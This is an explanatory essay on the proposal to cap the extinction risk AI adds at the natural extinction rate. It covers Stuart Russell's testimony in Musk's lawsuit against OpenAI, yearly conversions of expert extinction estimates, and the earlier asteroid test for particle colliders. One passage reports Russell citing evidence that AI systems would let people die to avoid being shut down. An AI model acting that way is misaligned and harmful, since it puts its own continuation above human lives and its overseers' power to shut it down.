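# Natural extinction risk as a limit on the extinction risk AI may add

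## What the proposal says and how to read its numbers

The natural ceiling is a proposed rule that the extinction risk artificial intelligence adds each year should not exceed the natural extinction rate, which is the chance per year that causes other than human activity wipe out humanity. These causes include asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nearby exploding stars and natural hazards that nobody has identified yet. Physicists discussed a rule of this kind for particle colliders around 2000, called the asteroid test. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued for one for AI in December 2025 testimony, which PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes.

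Other industries commonly set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold and lists risk tolerance among its other names. A risk tolerance is the level of risk a decision-maker declares acceptable before looking at a particular case. AI companies mostly don't set one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of the most capable general-purpose models usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safety measures. These thresholds use ability as a proxy for risk, so developers don't have to state an acceptable probability of disaster.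 The natural ceiling sets a numerical limit on that probability. Its supporters base the limit on natural extinction risk, so they don't first have to agree on how much risk is worth running.

### Limit, threshold or comparison

People who compare the extinction risk from AI with that from asteroids may be making different claims. One is that the risk from AI must not exceed the natural extinction rate. This limit would rule out any project above it, whatever the benefits, but a project below it may still be a bad idea for other reasons. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the physicist Adrian Kent (2003), gives a version for physics experiments, in which a new artificial risk is acceptable only if it is smaller than the natural risks that people cannot currently avoid.

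The rule becomes much more permissive without the word "only". Kent also records the view that a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than existing risks. Here the natural rate works as a negligible-risk threshold, a level below which a risk is too small to need justification or regulation. A developer whose risk fell below the threshold would not have to explain its benefits to the public. Kent distinguishes "negligible" from "acceptable" because large benefits can make a risk acceptable but not negligible. The phrase "existing risks" loosens the rule further because it also covers human-made risks such as nuclear war, so the baseline rises with every new danger people create.

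British nuclear regulation shows why it helps to keep a limit on risk separate from the threshold below which risk is negligible. Regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. A plant that falls between the two is neither banned nor exempt from scrutiny. Using the natural extinction rate as both the limit and the threshold would remove this middle range. If that rate were one in a million per year, a risk slightly above it would be forbidden and a risk slightly below it would be accepted without question, although no one can measure extinction risk precisely enough to tell the two apart.

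The natural rate can also be used just to convey scale. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at about one in 10, a figure that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses at length. His figure for all natural causes together is about one in 10,000. The thousandfold difference can help in deciding where to direct effort, but it doesn't establish whether any level of AI risk is permissible.

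Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds for AI should inform decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. A regulator could take a similar middle position and treat the natural ceiling as a serious warning that other considerations might occasionally override.

All of these readings concern the risk that AI *adds*, so an AI industry exactly at the ceiling would double the risk that nature alone poses. Ziosi and colleagues describe how AI developers already reason about added or "marginal" risk, but against baselines that differ between firms and change over time, such as a company's own previous model or a competitor's. The worry is that each new model looks only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk climbs. The natural rate barely changes on human timescales, which is an advantage of using it as a baseline.

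The wording is less clear about whether AI should get credit for dangers it removes. Credit for natural hazards alone would matter little. The ceiling equals the total natural risk, so even if AI eliminated every natural hazard, its allowance could at most double. Credit for preventing nuclear wars or engineered plagues could be far larger and would change the character of the rule.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

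*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses extinction in its strict biological sense, meaning that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions of people or caused civilization to collapse would not count if some people survived. Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction by destroying the world's institutions would therefore also have to explain how the remaining people would die.

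An existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction. Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which covers extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. The term global catastrophic risk is wider and vaguer still. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) finds no single crisp definition of it. The term refers to serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, and only some such events would end in extinction.

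Mixing these categories biases the comparison, because the natural extinction rate covers only extinction, while many published figures for AI include other outcomes. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% probability to human extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome". Comparing such an answer with the natural extinction rate would include permanent dystopias caused by AI but exclude those with natural causes. Ord's two figures can be compared with each other because both cover existential catastrophe, but this also makes his natural total somewhat too broad to use directly as a natural extinction rate.

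### From a yearly rate to a century

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. The proviso is there because extinction can happen only once. Suppose that the hazard rate h is the same every year. Humanity then survives one year with probability 1 − h, two years with probability (1 − h)², and T years with probability (1 − h) to the power T. For small h this is almost exactly exp(−hT), so the chance of extinction at some point within T years is

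P = 1 − exp(−hT)

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the same formula. Over a century, a hazard rate of one in a million per year gives an hT of 0.0001 and a P of about one in 10,000. A rate of one in 10,000 per year gives an hT of 0.01 and a P of about 1%. Multiplying the rate by the number of years gives nearly the same answer in both cases, as it does whenever hT is much smaller than one. Over very long periods, the result is far too high. At one in 10,000 per year for 10,000 years, multiplication gives 100%, but the true chance of extinction is about 63%.

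A probability P over T years converts to a constant hazard rate of h = −ln(1 − P)/T per year. Ord's estimate of one in 10 for AI over a century corresponds to roughly one in 950 per year.

That last conversion may mislead, because nobody knows whether the risk from AI would be constant. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that the formula still holds for a changing rate if h is the average over the period, but an average doesn't show how the rate changes within that period. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which the hazard rate grows with the logarithm of consumption. If AI makes consumption grow exponentially, the hazard rate rises linearly, and humanity's expected lifespan is inversely proportional to the square root of the growth rate, so quadrupling the growth rate halves the expected lifespan. In such a world, AI could stay under a yearly ceiling at first and exceed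 it a few decades later, with no single event to mark the change.

A deeper difficulty is that some risks do not build up year by year. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as a condition lasts, so every additional year on a planet exposed to asteroids adds a little danger. A transition risk is taken once, in passing from one condition to another, and McAleese puts the creation of the first superintelligent AI in this class. The formula suits state risks. But suppose that building a certain system carries a one-off 1% chance of extinction. One analyst might assign the whole 1% to the year of its launch, while another might spread it over a century and report about one in 10,000 per year. Spread over 20,000 years, it comes to about one in two million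 per year, which is below a ceiling of one in a million, though the danger to the people alive at the launch has not changed. Applying a yearly ceiling to a transition risk therefore requires agreement on how many years to spread the risk over.

### A hundredfold mistake

Ord's total for natural risk is easy to misread as a yearly figure. In a Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave the total as "about one in 10,000" for the next century, which is about one in a million per year. McAleese makes the conversion correctly. Reading one in 10,000 as the yearly risk makes the natural rate, and any limit based on it, a hundred times too high. That error is much larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. Ord describes them as good to an order of magnitude, and the book's caption allows each to be off by a factor of three either way.

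It is easy to mistake a risk of one in 10,000 per century for a yearly risk, partly because yearly figures near one in 10,000 also appear in this literature, including in a paper Ord co-wrote. *Pangea the worst of times*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about ancient mass extinctions, made this mistake when it objected to Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes, which is also one in 10,000 per century. The post argued that, at that risk, *Homo sapiens* would already have gone through such a disaster 20 times. A commenter pointed out that the figure was per century. Two hundred thousand years are 2,000 centuries, so one should expect about 0.2 such events, and the survival of the species is no surprise. The post now says "twice" instead of "20 times", beneath a note that the numbers are wrong, but "twice" is still ten times too high.

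### Upper bounds and estimates

An upper bound is a value that the true risk is very probably below, not an estimate of the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude from how long humans have survived that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000, and probably below one in 870,000 if one counts the whole genus *Homo*. Both statements would still be true if the real rate were one in a billion. Kent makes the same point about physicists' bounds on the risk of collider accidents, which were compatible with a true risk of zero.

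A cautious regulator setting such a ceiling would want a high estimate of AI risk and a low estimate of natural risk. An upper bound is therefore appropriate for AI. If AI risk is surely below some level, and that level is under the ceiling, then AI risk is under the ceiling too. Kent suggests testing such a bound by asking whether you would be content to go ahead if you knew the risk was exactly that high. Using an upper bound for natural risk, however, can make the ceiling too permissive. Suppose regulators set the ceiling at one in 14,000 per year and the true natural rate is one in 100 million. AI developers could then add about 7,000 times the natural risk while staying within the rule.

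### What the ceilings mean in expected deaths

For the natural extinction risk per year, some people use one in 10,000, others use one in a million or one in 100 million, and some estimates are far lower. Probabilities this small are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them into expected deaths, the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Extinction would kill everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people.

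| Yearly ceiling | Chance of extinction over a century | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1% | about 830,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 10,000 | about 8,300 |
| 1 in 100 million | about 1 in a million | about 83 |

These figures are averages, not forecasts of each year's deaths. In almost every year the risk would kill no one, and in one year it would kill everybody. Kent still defends the measure and thinks that, if anything, it understates the harm. Standard risk analysis assumes that people are averse to risk and that losing many lives at once is at least as bad as losing the same number one at a time. On those assumptions, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8.3 billion people is at least as bad as the certainty of killing 8,300. One can then ask whether a government would license an industry that was sure to kill that many members of the public each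 year.

Expected deaths also leave out everyone who would have been born later. Kent makes a deliberately crude estimate of that loss. If ten billion people are alive at any time, each lives a hundred years and Earth stays habitable for another billion years, extinction now would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the number of people alive. Kent accepts that counting these lives is controversial, since it is not obvious who suffers the loss if they are never born. Readers who leave them out can use the table as it stands, but even its lowest ceiling will seem very high to anyone who counts them.

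## Stuart Russell's proposal for AI

Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, proposed his natural ceiling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of turning it into a for-profit business without his knowledge. Russell, Musk's AI safety expert, testified on 2 December 2025, before the trial, and PC Gamer later published extracts.

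Stuart Russell was asked whether there is a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the extinction risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human ability in almost every field. He gave no percentage but answered that people need to be confident that this risk is "comparable or better than the background risk" from asteroids. He added that the risk humanity would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year".

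Russell's answer uses one number for both the risk from asteroids and the risk people would accept from a technology, though the two need not match. In the published exchange, he gave no calculation for it. He also spoke of asteroids "and so on", which leaves open how many natural hazards he meant to include. Ord puts the total risk from all natural causes at about one in a million per year. A ceiling at that level would let AI add 100 times as much risk as Russell's number allows.

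Russell's demand for confidence puts the burden of proof on developers. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, the columnist Tanit Koch writes that Russell wants developers to show, before they release a product, that the risk of losing control of it is below a defined threshold. A limit on loss of control would be stricter than the same limit on extinction, because people might lose control of an AI system and survive.

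Russell didn't claim to know the actual risk. He testified that he couldn't say where the widely quoted estimates come from. In PC Gamer's extract he credits a 25% estimate to the economist Daron Acemoglu, which may be a slip or a transcription error for Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has given that figure in public. Russell argued that leading researchers and company heads put the risk far above one in 100 million and say nothing to suggest it is nearly that low. He also mentioned evidence that AI systems would let people die to avoid being shut down. That evidence is a reason to doubt that the systems are safe, but it doesn't give a probability of extinction.

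### The dispute in court

OpenAI asked the court to exclude Russell's evidence. Its motion, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist". The Midas Project, a civil society group that OpenAI had subpoenaed in the same dispute, accused the company of a double standard. Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But the statement gave no probability, so Altman could consistently sign it and object to Russell's use of numbers.

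At a hearing on 13 March 2026, the lawyers argued mainly about the numbers. Local News Matters reports that OpenAI's lawyer attributed to Russell an estimate of 1 to 3 percent per year over ten years. The lawyer argued that this estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers replied that they cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk exists. Yearly rates of 1 to 3 percent add up to about 10 to 26 percent over ten years, which is close to the range of estimates from company heads. OpenAI's lawyer may therefore have been describing other people's estimates, converted into yearly rates.

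In *Pretrial Order No. 2*, issued on 25 March 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found Russell qualified and admitted three of his four opinions: that AI is a powerful technology, that it presents substantial risks without further progress in controlling it, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue AGI anyway. She excluded the fourth, that AI's risks could become catastrophic if nobody addressed them adequately. Russell had supported it with other people's extinction probabilities, and Musk's side confirmed that Russell didn't adopt them as his own. The judge wrote that an expert witness can't simply pass on hearsay. She also found that, to the extent the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

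NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo raised the matter again on 30 April, after the trial had begun. Molo said it was ironic to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jury. Gonzalez Rogers answered that Russell could testify to the risks she had found credible, but not to extinction or catastrophe. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said. The claims before her concerned a charitable trust, and she thought another federal court might one day hold a trial on AI's harms.

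Russell told the jury about cybersecurity threats, AI systems with the wrong goals and the pressure to reach AGI first. He spoke of a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*. The case ended on 18 May without a finding on these issues. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury decided after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted its verdict.

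The judge's written order concerned estimates of the probability that AI causes extinction. She objected that no witness would defend them as his own, and she didn't assess the figure of one in 100 million or the comparison with asteroids. Rules of evidence protect jurors from claims that nobody in the courtroom can be questioned about. Safety regulators, by contrast, can require a company to produce the missing analysis. The lack of a reliable estimate counted against Russell in court, but it would count against the developer under his proposal.

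### From nuclear meltdowns to one in 100 million

Russell has also reached a similar figure without relying on asteroids. In a December 2025 interview with the journalist Damian Whitworth (*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*), he supposed that people would tolerate a one-in-ten-million yearly risk of a reactor meltdown, and argued that the limit for extinction must then lie somewhere from one in 100 million down to one in a billion.

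The reasoning is that extinction is worse than a meltdown, so people should tolerate a smaller chance of it. Few would dispute that, but it doesn't explain why the chance should be 10 to 100 times smaller. If the limits were set to keep expected deaths equal, a factor of 100 would be right only for a meltdown that killed 83 million people, and a factor of 10 only for one that killed 830 million. For a meltdown that killed 10,000 people, the same rule would put the limit on extinction at about one in 8 trillion per year. Russell's range makes more sense as the loosest limit the comparison could support.

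The starting figure is uncertain too. In Koch's account, Russell puts the accepted risk of a meltdown at one in a million per year, ten times the figure in Whitworth's. The limit also depends on whether the figure applies to one reactor or to all of them. A ceiling for AI would cover the whole industry, so the matching nuclear figure is the combined risk from every reactor in the world. With roughly 400 reactors now operating, a risk of one in ten million for each adds up to about one in 25,000. Making that 10 to 100 times stricter gives an extinction limit between one in 250,000 and one in 2.5 million per year, far looser than the figure Russell gave in court. The same argument can produce limits millions of times apart, depending on choices left open by the nuclear comparison.

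Asteroids and reactors both lead to about one in 100 million, but neither figure is evidence about the other because they measure different things. The asteroid rate depends on how many large objects cross Earth's orbit and what an impact would do to people, while the reactor limit depends on what engineers can achieve and what the public will tolerate in exchange for electricity. Two figures that agree do support each other when they measure the same quantity and don't share a source of error. The step from meltdown to extinction is also imprecise enough that someone who already had one in 100 million in mind could easily arrive at it.

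If astronomers discovered that the asteroid risk was 100 times lower than they had thought, a ceiling based on asteroids would become 100 times stricter, while one based on reactors would stay the same. Anyone who used both arguments would then have to decide which one justified the limit. If they chose the reactor argument, the ceiling would be based on human risk tolerance, and the asteroids would be only an illustration.

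Some people object to AI risk without relying on either comparison. Fortune quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, who argues that extinction is so bad that even a 1% chance of it would matter. Bengio's 1% is a million times larger than Russell's one in 100 million, but an estimated risk of 10% is too high by both standards. The difference would affect the decision only if developers got the risk well below 1%. Russell's standard would still forbid an AI system with a one-in-a-million yearly risk, whereas an objection to a 1% chance wouldn't determine whether that risk is acceptable.

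### Expert estimates as yearly rates

Russell told Whitworth that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". His range runs from one in 100 million to one in a billion, and multiplying the first by 100,000 or the second by a million gives an AI risk of about one in 1,000 per year. A 10% chance of extinction spread over a century gives almost exactly that rate. The same 10% spread over ten years gives a rate ten times higher, so the size of the multiple depends heavily on the period an expert has in mind.

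Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, gave a time period for his estimate of the risk from AI. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger backed him publicly. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes his post saying that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". His estimate is of extinction in the strict sense, so one can compare it directly with the natural extinction rate.

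If the chance is exactly 10% and the hazard rate is the same in each of the ten years, then

h = −ln(1 − 0.10)/10 ≈ 0.0105

or about 1.05% per year, roughly one in 95. That is about 100 times a ceiling of one in 10,000 per year, 10,000 times a ceiling of one in a million and a million times a ceiling of one in 100 million. Because Hubinger said "greater than" 10%, these multiples are minimums. In expected deaths, a rate of 1.05% comes to about 87 million people per year. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses the same kind of arithmetic to explain why he takes the subject seriously without knowing how worried he should be. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by just 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

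Most other well-known estimates have no stated time period. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several, including those of Musk, Amodei and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The table converts them twice, assuming the risk is spread evenly over ten years and then over a century.

| Person | Estimate | Yearly rate over 10 years | Yearly rate over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
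| Hinton | 10% to 20%, extinction | 1.05% to 2.2% | 0.11% to 0.22% |
| Musk | up to 20%, catastrophe | up to 2.2% | up to 0.22% |
| Amodei | 25%, things go "really, really badly" | 2.9% | 0.29% |

Amodei's figure covers more than extinction, so it overstates the risk that the ceiling is meant to limit. Even the lowest rate in the table, about one in 950 per year, is ten times a ceiling of one in 10,000 and 100,000 times Russell's ceiling. Choosing a decade or a century as the period would therefore not change the result under any of the three ceilings.

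Spreading the risk evenly is a simplification that doesn't fit Hubinger's own view. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* quotes him as writing that "the risk from present models is low". He worries that AI will build smarter versions of itself until it reaches superintelligence. If, for example, the risk were negligible for the first seven years and the whole 10% fell in the last three, AI would satisfy even Russell's ceiling until the eighth year, when the rate would jump to about 3.5% per year, 3.5 million times the limit. A regulator who checked only the current year's risk would see no problem until the dangerous systems already existed. To be useful, the ceiling would have to apply to the risk from systems that companies plan to build.

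### Doubts about the estimates

All of these figures are personal judgements. There is no record of how often civilizations survive developing superintelligent AI, and no agreed model for calculating the probability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and it quotes Hinton, whose own estimate is among the best known, as saying that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". The estimates vary enormously. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, thinks it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some estimates cover only literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

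Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that the danger is poorly defined. Risk analysts often calculate a risk by multiplying the probability of a hazard by the value and vulnerability of whatever is exposed to it. In the extinction debate, the exposure is clear, since it includes everyone alive and perhaps everyone who would live later, but the hazard is just "AI", a word that covers many different technologies. A natural ceiling needs a more specific hazard, such as an asteroid of a given size, because a regulator has to know which systems count towards the total. Benthall also notes that the latest warnings came as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. That may be a reason to distrust the companies' motives, but it doesn't show whether an estimate is too high or too low.

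Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more concerned that some people will use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others than that AI will cause extinction. He objects less to the level of Russell's limit than to limiting extinction in particular. An industry could stay within that limit and still help governments or criminals kill millions of people. Russell partly addresses this in NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, where he asks governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". If they used his extinction limit as a guide and kept expected deaths equal, the limit for a disaster that killed a million people would be about one in 12,000 per year.

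The sceptics give good reasons not to treat "a million times too dangerous" as a measurement, but their doubts give less support to the claim that AI meets the ceiling. If Hubinger's estimate is 1,000 times too high and the real rate is about one in 95,000 per year, AI would satisfy a ceiling of one in 10,000 but still exceed one in a million by a factor of about ten and Russell's limit by a factor of about 1,000. LeCun's comparison doesn't establish that AI meets Russell's limit either. If the chance of a nuclear holocaust were one in 1,000 per year, the risk from AI could be 100 times smaller and still be 1,000 times over that limit.

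The figures for AI risk and natural risk also differ in kind. Axios reports that inside AI labs, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A researcher might give a 10% chance to a theory on which superintelligent AI kills everyone within a decade, and a 90% chance to a theory on which it is harmless. That 10% describes the researcher's doubt about which theory is right, whereas an asteroid rate describes how often impacts happen. New evidence could move the AI figure close to zero or close to 100% without any change in the technology. To bring it below Russell's ceiling, however, the evidence would have to convince the researcher that the first theory has less than one chance in ten million of being right.

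## The asteroid test for particle colliders

Physicists debated a limit much like Russell's about 25 years before he testified. The debate arose over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) traces the alarm to the July 1999 issue of *Scientific American*, in which a reader, Walter Wagner, raised the fear that RHIC might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this wasn't credible, but added that RHIC might produce "strangelets". Reporters were soon asking whether the machine was safe.

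Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report. Three others wrote a separate paper at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN was planning its own heavy-ion experiment, ALICE, so neither laboratory was neutral.

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter with many strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary nuclei. It would be dangerous only if it had a negative charge and lasted long enough to come to rest. It would then attract and absorb positively charged nuclei, one after another, until the whole Earth had become a ball with a radius of about 100 metres. Theory gave reasons to doubt every step. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of the Brookhaven report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues repeat a comparison between making a strangelet in such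 a hot collision and making an ice cube in a furnace. But nobody could solve the equations for so many quarks at once, so both groups also looked for evidence in space.

### Bounds from the Moon and exploding stars

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some of them are heavy nuclei. If collisions between heavy nuclei could make dangerous strangelets, cosmic rays should have made some long ago, and the damage should be visible.

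The Brookhaven group chose the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it and plenty of iron on its surface. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that iron nuclei have hit iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times in five billion years, counting collisions at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator or above. Most strangelets would break up before they came to rest, so the authors cut this number by a factor of a million, to 10²². If each collision has a probability p of making a dangerous strangelet, the Moon should have received about 10²² × p of them. It is still there, so p is probably no more than about 10⁻²². RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years, so the bound on the chance of disaster over that time is

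2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻²² = 2 × 10⁻¹¹

or one in 50 billion. This is the most favourable case. Counting only iron collisions at RHIC's full energy weakens the bound to one in 100,000. Counting incoming nuclei as heavy as gold, but at the lower energy, gives one in 500,000. If only gold-like nuclei at full energy count, the Moon has had too few collisions to give any bound.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) found a further weakness in the argument in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, the debris flies forward at nearly the speed of light, and any strangelet in it would probably shatter in the lunar soil. At RHIC, two beams of equal energy collide head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive. Dar and his colleagues therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Slow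 strangelets from these collisions would drift in interstellar gas until the gas formed stars, and each contaminated star would eventually explode like a supernova.

Astronomers see about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could raise that rate by at most 50% without anyone noticing. That put p below 10⁻¹⁹, which means a risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of running, or one in 50 million over ten years. If strangelets consumed stars too slowly to cause an explosion, the extra starlight would still give a bound, though one up to 100 times weaker.

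These bounds rest on assumptions about particles that nobody has seen. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, deliberately looked for ways the bounds could fail and found several. For example, a strangelet that lasted between a millionth of a second and a million years could live long enough to destroy the Earth but would decay in space before it reached a star, so the supernova rate would not be evidence about the danger. Jaffe and colleagues considered such possibilities highly contrived but conceded that observation alone gave no fully satisfactory bound under worst-case assumptions.

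### From asteroids to one in a billion

Neither group began with an agreed limit on the risk. Physicists at Los Alamos had faced the same problem in the 1940s, when they considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Kent recounts a 1959 magazine interview in which the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower.

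The Los Alamos analysis gives reasons to think the reaction could not sustain itself, but it does not contain this figure or any other probability. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, about the figure. Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". The figure is therefore poor evidence of the bomb's risk, though it is better evidence of how much risk Compton would accept in wartime. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

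By 2000 some physicists were using natural risks to set a limit on the acceptable risk from colliders. Kent calls their reasoning the argument of dominant risk. It holds that people can accept a new danger if it is smaller than one they already live with. The comparison can be with all existing risks or only with unavoidable natural ones. Either version is stricter if the new risk must be "very small compared to" the old one rather than just smaller.

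To turn the natural version into a number, Kent used the largest natural extinction risk for which he thought a reasonable estimate existed. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Such an impact would very probably cause mass extinctions, and humans might well be among the species lost. Allowing up to another factor of ten for the chance that humans survive gives a natural risk between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. An artificial extinction risk passes the asteroid test if it is below the lower figure, about one in a billion per year. Russell's limit for AI is at the upper end of the same range.

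*Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (Calogero 2001) also starts from the asteroid figure of one in 100 million. Calogero, an Italian theoretical physicist and former head of the scientists' disarmament organisation Pugwash, thought that any man-made risk of total catastrophe should be smaller than any natural one. He suggested dividing the natural rate by as much as 10,000, and would probably have approved a worthwhile project if its risk was reliably guaranteed to be below one in a trillion per year.

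Calogero had in mind only large projects, of which there are few. If each of the six billion people then alive had run one project with a one-in-a-trillion yearly risk, the total risk would have been 0.6% per year, or about 45% over a century. The asteroid test has the same gap, because it applies to one experiment at a time and doesn't limit how many experiments may pass. A ceiling on the AI industry's total risk would avoid this problem, but regulators would have to divide the allowed risk among companies.

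The evidence that laboratories considered the asteroid test comes from a footnote by Kent. He writes that several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed versions of the test as a possible justification for accepting the two groups' bounds. He cites a Brookhaven memo to Marburger and a colleague, dated 17 February 2000, a few months before RHIC began its collisions. This is good evidence that officials discussed the test, but not that either laboratory adopted it. Dar and colleagues don't mention the test, and Jaffe and colleagues decline to set any acceptable limit.

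A limit of one in a billion per year allows a total risk of one in 100 million over ten years. The table compares each bound on RHIC's risk with that total to show whether RHIC would have passed. It also gives the expected deaths if the risk equaled the bound, for a world population of six billion.

| Evidence | Bound for ten years | Compared with the asteroid test | Expected deaths at the bound |
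|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron at lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 500 times below | 0.12 |
| Moon, gold-like nuclei at lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 200 times above | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 times above | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold-like nuclei at RHIC's energy | none | no result | no result |
| Supernovae, fast destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 times above | 120 |
| Starlight, slow destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 200 times above | depends on how slow |

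If a bound is above the limit, the observation can't establish that the experiment passes, though it might still pass. The main supernova bound would have been well below the limit if the natural rate had been one in 100 million instead. Uncertainty about whether humans would survive a large impact was therefore enough to change the result.

### Stricter limits from expected deaths

Kent thought that even one in a billion was far too high. Apart from his moral objections to using nature as a measure, he proposed a rival standard based on how societies treat other deaths. He began with the CERN group's main bound of one in 50 million, which for an individual is a trivial risk, comparable to an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But a one in 50 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths. Kent was confident that no government would have authorised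 RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and he guessed that most people would put the acceptable number at around ten or fewer. To keep expected deaths below one, the risk would have to be under 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

He then compared this with British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of disposal sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million per year. That figure applied to the people most at risk, and a typical accident might kill about five of them. One in a million times five is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths per year. For an accident that would kill six billion people, the matching probability is

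5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 6 × 10⁹ ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

or about one in a quadrillion. Kent's crude estimate of future lives makes extinction ten million times worse again, so counting those lives lowers the limit to 10⁻²² per year. In both cases he wanted the actual risk to be well below the figure.

The asteroid test is therefore a million times looser than a limit consistent with radiation policy, and Russell's is ten million times looser. The exact gap depends on the policy used for comparison, and few industries have standards as strict as radiation's.

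A stronger objection is that the calculation ignores benefits. Kent partly accepts this, because RHIC might contribute to an unforeseen discovery that saves a great many lives. The chance of that, though small, need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵, so speculative benefits can matter as much as speculative disasters. But he points out that the laboratories had called the risk negligible and had not argued that it was worth taking. The American judge Richard Posner did a cost-benefit analysis in a 2004 book and, according to Johnson, found that RHIC was probably not worth the risk.

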